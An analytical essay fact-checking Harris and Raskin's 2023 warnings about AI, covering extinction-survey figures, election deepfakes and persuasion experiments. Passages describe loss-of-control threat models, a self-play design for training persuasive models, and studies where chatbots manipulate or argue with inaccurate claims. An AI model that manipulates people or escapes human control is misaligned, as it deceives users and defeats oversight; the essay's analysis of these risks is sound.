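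Harris's claim about chemistry is the hardest to trace, and he named no source for it. He said that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", that ChatGPT was better at it than many systems built for the purpose, and that OpenAI had therefore given 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from supplies bought at Home Depot. He probably meant a February 2023 paper in which Kevin Jablonka and colleagues found that GPT-3 could predict the properties of molecules and materials as well as specialised software, or better when data were scarce. But that model was not ChatGPT, and it had not taught itself chemistry, because the team had first trained it on chemical examples.

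Predicting whether a compound will dissolve is also very different from making a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and its own plant, but the sarin it released was impure. Harris's claim was wrong about ChatGPT in March 2023, but more accurate as a forecast of what models would know. In a 2025 test with more than 2,700 questions, Jablonka and another group of colleagues found that the best models outscored the average chemist, although the models failed some basic questions and were overconfident.

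### AI that improves AI

Raskin then said that nuclear weapons do not make stronger nuclear weapons, "But AI makes stronger AI." This claim also went beyond the social-media precedent, because a newsfeed gets better at holding attention as people click but does not help design the next newsfeed.

Raskin gave three kinds of evidence. Researchers had found a way for a model to write its own training data, keep the useful part and learn from it. Another model had made a quarter of the programs it was given run 2.5 times faster, though he said that nobody had yet fully applied it to its own code. OpenAI had also released Whisper, which turns speech into text, and he inferred that the company had built it to get more training data from YouTube and podcasts. The *New York Times* later supported this inference, reporting in April 2024 that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million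 hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4.

From this Raskin concluded that AI was moving onto a "double exponential curve", in which the rate of growth itself keeps growing. His examples do not establish that. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) mentions a study that used a method similar to the one for training data and raised a model's score on school maths problems from 74 to 82 per cent. That gain is useful, but progress accelerates only if each new round of training improves the model more than the last, and Raskin had no evidence about later rounds.

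Raskin's best technical claim was about forecasts of AI's progress in competition mathematics. In 2021 Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had paid professional forecasters to predict AI's best scores on several tests. One was MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3. They had not expected a score above 50 until 2025. Raskin slightly misdescribed the question as being about when AI would pass 80 per cent, but he was right that AI had done in under a year what the forecasters thought would take four.

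He had also picked the most dramatic of four results. Progress was much faster than expected on a broad test of knowledge and somewhat faster on understanding video. But it was slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the software, which was the only one of the four tests to measure reliability under attack.

Raskin added that AI would probably reach 100 per cent on such tests that year. By 30 June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 per cent. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3 per cent soon afterwards, but the test did not allow calculators. The best score before 2025 was 94.8 per cent, according to the answer to Matthew Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). That is above the 90 per cent Steinhardt used as a rough figure for experts, so Raskin's prediction was about a year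 early. His suggestion that even experts cannot keep up was less accurate. After the first surprise, Steinhardt made his own forecast for 2023, and the result fell close to the middle of his range.

### Slower release, research at full speed

Early in the talk, Harris said the speakers' warning was not about "the AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Raskin described the apocalypse as a story in which AI becomes smarter than humans, starts to improve itself and fulfils a request in a way that kills everyone. He called this "a significant and real concern" but said it was "not what we're here to talk about".

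They said they were setting aside the danger of people failing to control AI, but they kept bringing it up. The survey figure they used at the beginning and again near the end is about that danger, and when Raskin argued that AI makes stronger AI, he was describing the step at which control fails. Despite the disclaimer, an audience that heard the comparison with a plane that has a 10 per cent chance of crashing could easily have left more worried about extinction than about careless product launches.

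They proposed to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models. Harris said that the AI safety experts they had called all gave this answer. "This is not about stopping the research," he added. He compared releasing AI to the public with testing nuclear weapons above ground. He answered the objection that China would then overtake the United States by saying that American companies could go on doing research as fast as possible and release less of it.

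Raskin passed on two further suggestions. A company should have to know who its customers are before it gives them a new model, and it should be liable if the model leaks and someone does harm with it. His example was a model that Facebook had released to researchers 13 days earlier, which leaked to the message board 4chan within days.

If the danger is that schools, companies and children come to depend on something nobody understands, slower release is the right remedy, and social media is a good precedent. Facebook's ranking could not hurt anyone until people were using Facebook. But a model that helps build a stronger model does so inside the company, before the public sees either. A lab could therefore follow the proposal for slower release exactly and still run the risk that Raskin had just described. The social-media precedent seems to have led the speakers to look for danger mainly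 at release.

Slower release also has a drawback, because outsiders find faults by using products. Raskin had posed as a 13-year-old on Snapchat that day and got the chatbot to give advice that no child should receive, which he could do only because the feature was public. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023) responds by distinguishing between testing a system with real people and building it straight into the services they depend on. This distinction is reasonable and suggests small releases before large ones, but it does not help with risks inside the lab.

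Harris went further later in March, when he joined the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. They asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The critics

Steven Levy, a veteran technology writer at WIRED, saw the New York version and responded that month with "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), itself hostile to Harris, reports that more than 100 people attended and that Levy compared the tone of *The Social Dilemma* to that of *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film that wildly exaggerated the dangers of marijuana. A frightening tone doesn't make a claim false, but the speakers' errors about theory of mind, alignment research and chemistry all made AI sound more alarming than the evidence justified, and honest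 mistakes would not usually all lean in the same direction.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had written a book about the press's turn against technology companies, published a longer criticism in Techdirt in April, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She argued that the speakers had reused the film's devices. The film had shown an algorithm as three men in a control room, and the talk presented language models as Gollems. In her view, both gave a technology almost godlike power over people and blamed it for harms that have many causes. She also objected to the survey, which few researchers had answered. On her blog, Weiss-Blatt (2023) called the approach "Panic-as-a-Business".

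She is right about causation, because Harris's list of what social media had done left out everything else that might have contributed. She is mostly right about the monsters too. Harris said he was not claiming the systems had minds or goals of their own, but within minutes Raskin asked the audience to imagine "this little alien" making strategic comments to a reporter.

Her complaint that the talk distracted people from real problems is weaker, because the talk covered two of the problems she lists, deepfakes and cybersecurity. Raskin showed the audience a voice cloned from three seconds of speech and code that could break into an email server. Harris made this easy to miss when he told the same audience that he and Raskin had not been talking about deepfakes.

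Harris said little in reply. When the journalist Kara Swisher pressed him about the survey after the New York event, he answered, "Don't trust one survey," according to The Daily Beast. The Center's podcast episode on AI myths, released on 11 May, addressed five objections, such as the view that AI is only a tool and the fear of falling behind China. None of the five concerned the accuracy of the talk, and the episode's published summary does not mention Levy or Weiss-Blatt. By then more than 1.6 million people had watched the talk on YouTube.

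## The NBC interview and the New York Times essay

Within two weeks of the San Francisco talk, Harris and Raskin took their warning to two much larger audiences. Lester Holt interviewed them for NBC Nightly News, one of the main American evening news programmes, in a report aired on about 22 March 2023. On 24 March the New York Times published an essay they had written with Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*.

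The talk lasted about an hour, while the NBC report ran for a few minutes and the essay takes about five minutes to read. The shorter versions left out most of the technical material, including the claims about theory of mind and nerve gas, and so contained fewer errors. Harris and Raskin kept the race between companies, the survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the comparison with boarding a plane that its own engineers distrust.

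### The interview

Holt reminded viewers that Harris and Raskin had warned about social media in *The Social Dilemma*. The broadcast included little else about social media, and neither guest explained how a newsfeed resembles a chatbot. The earlier warning served as a credential, so viewers could trust Harris and Raskin about AI without following the comparison.

Harris told Holt that ChatGPT had been like a starting gun, because other companies concluded that they would lose to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, if they did not release something too. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," he said, because companies cannot release AI that quickly "and also get it right". WilliamKiely's *Transcript* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 March, records the exchange.

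This is the argument Harris made about autoplay in his TED talk, without the part about advertising. ChatGPT had no ads in March 2023, so he could attribute the danger only to competition between companies.

Holt asked whether a chief executive could realistically pause. Harris agreed that no single company could, and proposed bringing the companies together for a "constructive positive dialogue", as governments had done to stop nuclear tests above ground. But he had just told Holt that the industry could not police itself, and a voluntary agreement between companies is a form of self-policing. The test ban was a treaty between states, which could watch for each other's explosions. Harris mentioned that the heads of the main AI labs had called for regulation, which would have been a better basis for his proposal.

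Harris also said that "no one is building the guard rails". Microsoft and Google told NBC that they had safeguards, and GPT-4 already refused some dangerous requests. Harris would have had a stronger case if he had said that nobody outside the companies was checking their safeguards.

### The essay

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, began with the plane comparison, then turned from engineering to culture. They called language the "operating system of human culture" because people use it to make laws, religions, money and stories. They argued that a machine that masters language could therefore gain control of a civilisation without robots or weapons. They imagined AI writing political speeches and holy books for new cults, until people lived inside illusions that no human had made.

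The New York Times essay, like the talk, described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and said that humanity had lost. It argued that if AI that only chose posts had done so much harm, AI that could write them would do more.

The evidence for this argument's premise is mixed. Harari and colleagues linked to two Wall Street Journal reports on Facebook's internal research, and to a poll in which 61 per cent of Republicans still believed that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election fairly. The poll is evidence of deep disagreement, but not that newsfeeds caused it, since Donald Trump had been making the same claim to his voters at rallies and on television.

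The essay also does too little to show that a machine that writes well could control a culture. The authors pointed out that no human can now beat a computer at chess and asked what would happen when the same became true of art, politics and religion. But chess has rules that decide who has won. A machine could write better sermons than any priest and still have no congregation. Harris's older argument explained software's influence over people by engagement optimisation, and the essay has no equivalent explanation for language models.

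The interview and the essay also differ over who is to blame. In the interview it is the companies, which are moving too fast because their rivals are. The essay also starts with technology companies "caught in a race", but it ends with an "alien intelligence" that humanity must master "before it masters us". NBC's viewers could conclude that the remedy was to restrain a few firms, while the essay's readers could reasonably conclude that the machine itself was the adversary. The second conclusion is much closer to the story Raskin had said on 9 March they were not there to tell.

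The essay called on world leaders to "buy time" for institutions to adapt, and answered worries about China by arguing that uncontrolled release could itself make the West lose. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, a Fortune report from the same day, observed that the essay offered no specific ideas for regulation or legislation. That is a little harsh, because the essay compared AI with medicines, which companies must test before selling, though it named no agency, law or deadline.

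Like the talk, the interview and the essay focused on the release of AI systems. The essay argued that systems as powerful as GPT-4 should not be "entangled with the lives of billions of people" faster than cultures could absorb them. Neither the interview nor the essay called for changes inside the labs.

### Where the phrase went

NBC used "race to recklessness" in the headline of its online video, and the phrase has been associated with Harris since. GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, a podcast interview by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, uses a close variant in its title.

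By 2026 the phrase had reached local opinion pages. In *How to prevent an AI race to recklessness*, a column in an Oregon newspaper, Conkling credits it to Harris but applies it mainly to jobs. He writes that companies are racing to replace human workers, and he worries about robots and concentrated wealth. He also uses Harris's 30-to-one ratio differently. In the 2023 talk, it compared the number of people building AI with the number working on safety, whereas Conkling gives it as the ratio of investment.

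On 19 September 2026, FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) carried a full interview with Harris under the headline "A Race To Recklessness?" The interview was prompted by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. Harris discussed safety tests that had gone wrong and calls for the industry to hold back. In 2023 he had described companies rushing products to the public, but this interview was mostly about what happens while companies build and test AI.

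The phrase "race to recklessness" is loose enough to cover careless launches, lost jobs and dangerous experiments, which probably helped it last. This looseness also makes the argument hard to check, because a prediction of "recklessness" can look correct whichever of these dangers appears.

### Half of AI researchers

The extinction figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17 per cent. Each participant received a random selection of the questions.

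Three questions concerned outcomes as bad as extinction. Harris, Holt and the essay each used wording that resembles a different one. Sundin (2023) gives the number of answers to each question in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, an article for the optimistic news site Warp News.

| Where the claim appeared | How it described the danger | Closest survey question | People who answered | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
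|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, 9 March | Humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI" | Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| NBC, about 22 March | An "extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | Whether the long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 48% |
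| New York Times, 24 March | Extinction or similar disempowerment "from future A.I. systems" | Extinction or similar disempowerment because of future AI advances | 149 | 5% | Half at most |

The exact wording matters most for the two smaller questions. In one, AI Impacts asked what probability people put on "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction or similarly ...". The other question replaces "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" with "future AI advances" and is otherwise identical.

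Holt's version was the most accurate. He said "nearly half", which fits 48 per cent, and kept the vaguer phrase about an extremely bad outcome. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that many respondents probably had something like extinction in mind, since the questions that explicitly mention extinction produced similar answers.

Harris gave the correct number in the talk. Of the 162 people who answered the question about control, 81 put the chance at 10 per cent or more. He left out disempowerment, though, which differs from extinction because people survive but no longer run their own affairs. He also spoke of "AI researchers" in general, although the figure covered only those who had replied.

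The essay described the survey least accurately. Harari and colleagues wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been asked, and that half of them gave 10 per cent or more. Roughly 700 people took any part in the survey, but only 149 answered the question that matches the essay's description of the danger. Their median answer was 5 per cent, so at least half of them gave 5 per cent or less. AI Impacts had also selected people from among researchers who published at two conferences, many of whom have nothing to do with the leading companies.

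The question about losing control has the higher median, which is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be chance, since different people answered the two questions. It also suggests that people tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

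Chance could easily explain the difference between the two figures. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5 to 10. If a few of the 81 respondents had written 5 instead of 10, the median would have fallen towards 5. No one has good reason to make much of the difference, including the critics who accused Harris of picking the higher figure.

### The plane

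Raskin asked Holt to suppose that half the engineers who built a plane said there was a 10 per cent chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. "Leave me at the gate!" Holt replied. The comparison turns an estimate of AI risk that few people know how to judge into the familiar decision of whether to board a plane.

The plane comparison doesn't depend on the disputed numbers. If half the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10 per cent and the other half put it at zero, the average would be 5 per cent, and still nobody would board. Airliners crash fatally less than once in a million flights, so even a 1 per cent risk would keep passengers away.

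It depends much more on the engineers knowing what they are talking about. Aircraft engineers have drawings, test results and records of thousands of earlier flights. The researchers in 2022 were guessing about systems that nobody had built. Sundin compared this to asking the Wright brothers, at the time of the first flight, about the safety of a jumbo jet. Grace partly agrees, and in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* she says that people should treat the answers as rough estimates. She defends asking for them because others had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey disproved that.

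Sundin's objection has lost some of its force. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Hubinger does work for a company building AI, but he is only one engineer, not half of those building it, and many people saw his post as either a blunder or marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

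The plane comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI, as if nothing were lost by staying at the gate. Patients accept operations with a real chance of killing them when the disease is worse. On average, the 559 people who answered the broadest survey question gave a 24 per cent probability to an "extremely good" long-run outcome and 14 per cent to an "extremely bad" one. Harris and Raskin do acknowledge the benefits elsewhere, and Harari and colleagues answered that a skyscraper of benefits is worthless if the foundation collapses. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts that there is a risk of collapse.

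The comparison with flying is too mild in one respect. People can avoid a plane crash by choosing not to fly, but extinction would also kill those who had rejected AI, so the decision cannot be left to each individual.

The plane comparison also makes slower release look like a complete remedy, because keeping people off a plane removes the danger. But the question Harris had quoted was about humans being unable to control AI, so he and Raskin were using a statistic about loss of control to argue for slower launches.

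### The critics of the survey claim

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and counted three uses of it in the talk. Sundin objected that only 4 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted had answered the question about control. The Daily Beast gave figures of 3 per cent of those contacted and 20 per cent of respondents, which fit the 149 people who answered the other question.

These percentages are arithmetically correct, but they are misleading as criticism because they imply that hundreds of researchers saw the question and declined to answer, when most of them never received it. AI Impacts reports that in the 2023 round, which used the same method, an average of 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. A random group of 162 is also large enough to be useful. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so the share of respondents giving 10 per cent or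 more was probably between 42 and 58 per cent.

The 17 per cent response rate is a better reason for doubt. The margin of error does not account for the 83 per cent who did not reply. If all of them would have given a chance below 10 per cent, the share giving at least 10 per cent would be about 9 per cent instead of 50. Nobody thinks the difference between the two groups was that large, but the survey did not measure it.

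Kara Swisher had similar doubts and got Harris to advise against trusting one survey. According to The Daily Beast, she described the source as a single question with around 150 responses in a survey that had not been peer reviewed. The Daily Beast accused Harris of hypocrisy for building the New York Times essay on that survey "weeks later".

Swisher's podcast interview with Harris probably came after the essay. The description of the episode, Vox Media's *A.I. Doomsday with Tristan Harris*, mentions the Senate testimony that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in May, about two months after the essay. Harris's own organization also shared the interview. The Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023) put it on the Center's podcast on 2 June and praised Swisher for challenging people to articulate their thinking.

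His answer to her was still weak. Comparing several surveys is good advice, but he had told audiences about only one and left out its response rate. The Daily Beast reported that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about technology, called the plane comparison "wildly misleading". Well-known journalists such as Anne Applebaum and Mehdi Hasan shared the essay, and the physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in Time.

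### What later surveys found

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023. It wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues, up from two, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question, including a new one limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was 10 per cent for the version that mentioned loss of control and 5 per cent for the other two.

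Depending on the wording of the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. IFLScience reports that on the broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the share fell to 38 per cent from 48 per cent the year before. That fall may reflect the wider group of authors surveyed more than any change of mind. Harris's "half" is therefore accurate for one of the four wordings, though "more than a third" would have covered them all.

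About 68 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of such AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast.

Some critics questioned who had taken part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who objected that the venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation and suspected that junior researchers with fewer emails to answer were more likely to respond.

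Grace's best reply is that the median chance of extinction was also 5 per cent among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. This makes it unlikely that people already very worried about AI produced the result, but it is still unclear whether people who have hardly thought about a question can give a meaningful probability for it. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and was still preparing its results when she wrote the FAQ.

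Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a separate University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought they were about equal, and 9 per cent saw more risks. The survey also asked an open question about what worried respondents most, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as evidence that few of them fear extinction. According to Grace, the response rate was only 4 per cent. The results are also compatible with those of Grace's survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

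## The prediction of a last human election

Harris and Raskin also made forecasts about elections that anyone could check within a few years, unlike an estimate of extinction. These forecasts grew out of the claim that social media had already caused a "breakdown of democracy". In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said he had wanted people to see that "if you know the incentives, you can actually know something about the future".

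### The forecasts

The best-known prediction is Raskin's line in the March 2023 talk that "2024 will be the last human election". Harris and Raskin said that candidates would become figureheads and "whoever has the greater compute power will win". Compute is the computing capacity needed to train and run AI. Campaigns had already begun testing different versions of their messages, they said, but AI would now write the messages, make the images and videos, and test them on the entire population. It would also run bots that spent the next six years building relationships with voters to persuade them.

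Taken literally, the prediction makes 2024 the last election that people would still decide, so it can only be tested by later ones. The first big American test is the midterms of November 2026, and the first presidential one comes in 2028. Raskin's six years run until 2029.

He gave a firmer date for his forecast about fakes, calling 2023 "the year that all content-based verification breaks". He meant that nobody could confirm who someone was from a voice or a face. He then told Lester Holt on NBC that by the election, about 20 months away, people would be unable to tell real from fake.

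The third forecast had no date. Raskin described a system he called AlphaPersuade, said it was "completely possible with today's technology", and predicted that it would become better at persuasion than any known human.

Social media made the first forecast easier to believe. Raskin said one could argue that computing power had started to decide elections in 2012 and 2016, and listeners who thought Facebook advertising had won the 2016 election for Donald Trump would see the forecast as a natural next step. But Hillary Clinton lost that year despite having more money and a larger data operation.

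In *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* (The Connector, April 2023), Micah Sifry called these claims "off the wall". He thought Harris and Raskin credited tools with power that belongs to states, corporations and rich owners, though he agreed that cloned voices would help scammers. He noted that the Republican National Committee had just used AI imagery in an ad, and was "pretty sure" this was not what Harris and Raskin had been warning about.

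### How AlphaPersuade would learn

The name comes from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Later versions learned entirely by self-play, in which the program plays against a copy of itself. After each batch of games, the training software adjusts the program to favour the moves that led to wins. The copy improves as well, so the program always has an opponent of about its own strength. Raskin said AlphaGo had played itself 44 million times in a couple of hours. That number matches the games that AlphaZero, a later program, played in nine hours of learning chess.

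Raskin replaced the board with a conversation. Two copies of a language model each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to say positive things about it. The copy that succeeds more often wins. A good player has to work out its opponent's topic, avoid praising it, and steer the conversation towards its own.

Self-play is powerful because small gains can compound without any human opponents. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training produces a version that beats the previous one in 60 per cent of games, which is odds of 3 to 2. If the odds multiply from round to round, the tenth version beats the original at odds of about 58 to 1, or 98 per cent of the time.

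In Go, this skill carries over to human opponents because the rules are the same. In Raskin's game, the winner is the player that best persuades a language model, and models and people may be persuaded by different things. A model might yield to an odd phrase that would put a person off. Developers could correct for this by having the system practise on real people, but that is slow and expensive, and self-play depends on playing millions of games quickly and at low cost. OpenAI has tested models for manipulation with a similar game, MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. A high score in that game does not show that a model can manipulate people.

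### Fakes in the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued before 2024 that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation. After that year's elections, they checked this prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using all 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide that WIRED magazine had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to want to improve their campaign material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, appeared as a likable cartoon and won the presidency.

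Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The most famous was a robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A voice impersonator could have recorded it, and regulators fined the man responsible $6 million under rules that apply with or without AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked falsehoods about the US election, found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI content.

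Kapoor and Narayanan's count is a weak test of Raskin's forecast, because a database of known fakes contains only those that somebody spotted. If people could not tell real from fake, the best fakes would be missing from it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the list may have gaps, and mention a German Marshall Fund list with 133 entries. Their cost estimates also apply to single recordings, whereas Raskin was worried about bots that could hold millions of separate conversations, which no team of impersonators could do for a few hundred dollars.

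The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, reached a similar conclusion. In May 2024 its researchers reported AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held or due since January 2023, according to King's College London's *AI enabled influence operations*. Their November review of the US campaign found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation than elsewhere, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Sam Stockwell, who led the work, told a parliamentary committee that the researchers had found no conclusive evidence that AI meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He gave two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*: AI produced little misleading material compared with politicians and influencers, and most people who consumed it already agreed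 with it.

Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* objects that researchers had too little data to declare that AI did not matter. That is fair, since a lack of evidence for an effect is a weaker reason to rule it out than a measurement showing none. But the forecast still fails, because it described a change so large that it would have been obvious without careful measurement.

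Raskin was closer to the truth on the narrower question of whether people can spot fakes. A pooled analysis of 56 studies, published in 2024, found that people recognised deepfakes with about 55 per cent accuracy, not much better than chance. But voters can usually go beyond the pictures and check who posted a video and whether a newspaper has reported the event.

Stockwell also found harms that would not show up in a count of swayed votes. People created pornographic deepfakes of female politicians in Britain, and some voters became unsure whether genuine material was real. One British candidate received abuse after a false rumour that he did not exist, which began because his profile picture looked edited with AI. Stockwell blamed exaggerated talk about AI and elections for contributing to such rumours, so warnings like Raskin's may themselves do harm.

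### The midterms of 2026

AI became a normal campaign tool two years later. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, published its first count of AI-made ads in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), finding at least $19.7 million of spending on them. By 4 September it had identified 164 ads and almost $80 million of spending, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The final figure was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). These figures are probably too low, because the project relied on news reports, disclaimers and its own staff to identify the ads.

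Few of the ads looked like attempts to pass off a fake as real. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, plotting with Bernie Sanders inside a Trojan horse that carried a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". *Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests that political consultants and influencers make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations.

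More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Supporters of Ken Paxton, for instance, ran an ad showing his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won the Republican Senate primary in Texas. His side then made several deepfakes of the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, who won the seat.

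NPR's headline claim that the ads "didn't sway voters" comes from strategists, not a measurement. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, so Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. The results still count against the idea that whoever has more AI wins, at least if spending on AI ads is a reasonable stand-in for computing power.

Evidence from the midterms on whether people can tell real from fake is also mixed. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, told NPR he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake". But in North Carolina, a state senator's ad showed an AI version of his opponent, Jessica Bichler, twisting into impossible yoga poses. The ad carried an AI label, but supporters still asked Bichler why she had agreed to be filmed, according to Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026). In Wesleyan's October count,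 only 27 per cent of AI ads had a disclaimer.

Chatbots were not much help to voters who wanted to check whether something was AI-made. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

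### What the persuasion experiments found

Raskin's claim about AlphaPersuade has held up much better. In December 2025, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in three countries. People rated the two leading candidates on a 100-point scale, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of them, and then rated both again.

| Country | Participants | Shift among voters leaning the other way |
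|---|---|---|
| United States, two months before the 2024 election | About 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris; 1.5 points towards Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The larger American figure is about four times the effect that researchers had measured for video ads in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so. Some of their claims were wrong, more often when the chatbot argued for the right-wing candidate.

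*Science* published a larger study the same day. Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Among people who had disagreed, the most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinion by about 25 points out of 100. In the conversations the researchers followed up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

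That extra training had the same aim as AlphaPersuade, but the models learned from conversations with people rather than by playing against copies of themselves. Raskin expected a machine that would win by modelling its opponent's mind, but in the *Science* study, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The chatbots gained most by packing more information into each conversation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that tailoring mattered more in a 2025 experiment with 900 people, where GPT-4 out-argued human opponents only when it knew basic facts about them, such as age and politics.

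*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a June preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with people who persuade for a living, which neither December study had done. It covered four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

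In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder whom Raskin had quoted in the 2023 talk, called the results "definitive". That is a little strong for a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and for a contest held entirely in text, which leaves out the effect of a canvasser's face and voice. The AI's advantage also came from speed, since coached experts matched it when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Still, three years after Raskin predicted a machine that could out-persuade any known human, researchers had something close to one, at least in writing.

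### From a conversation to a vote

An experiment measures a chatbot's effect on people who talk to it, but the effect on an election also depends on how many voters do. Lin's 3.9 points measure strength of preference, so a voter can move from 10 to 14 out of 100 and still vote the same way. But suppose, generously, that 4 in 100 people who talk to a campaign's chatbot switch sides, and that the campaign gets 5 per cent of all voters to talk to it, all of them leaning towards its opponent. Then 0.2 per cent of voters switch, and the margin moves by 0.4 points because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. If a third of the effect lasts until polling day, about 0.13 points remain.

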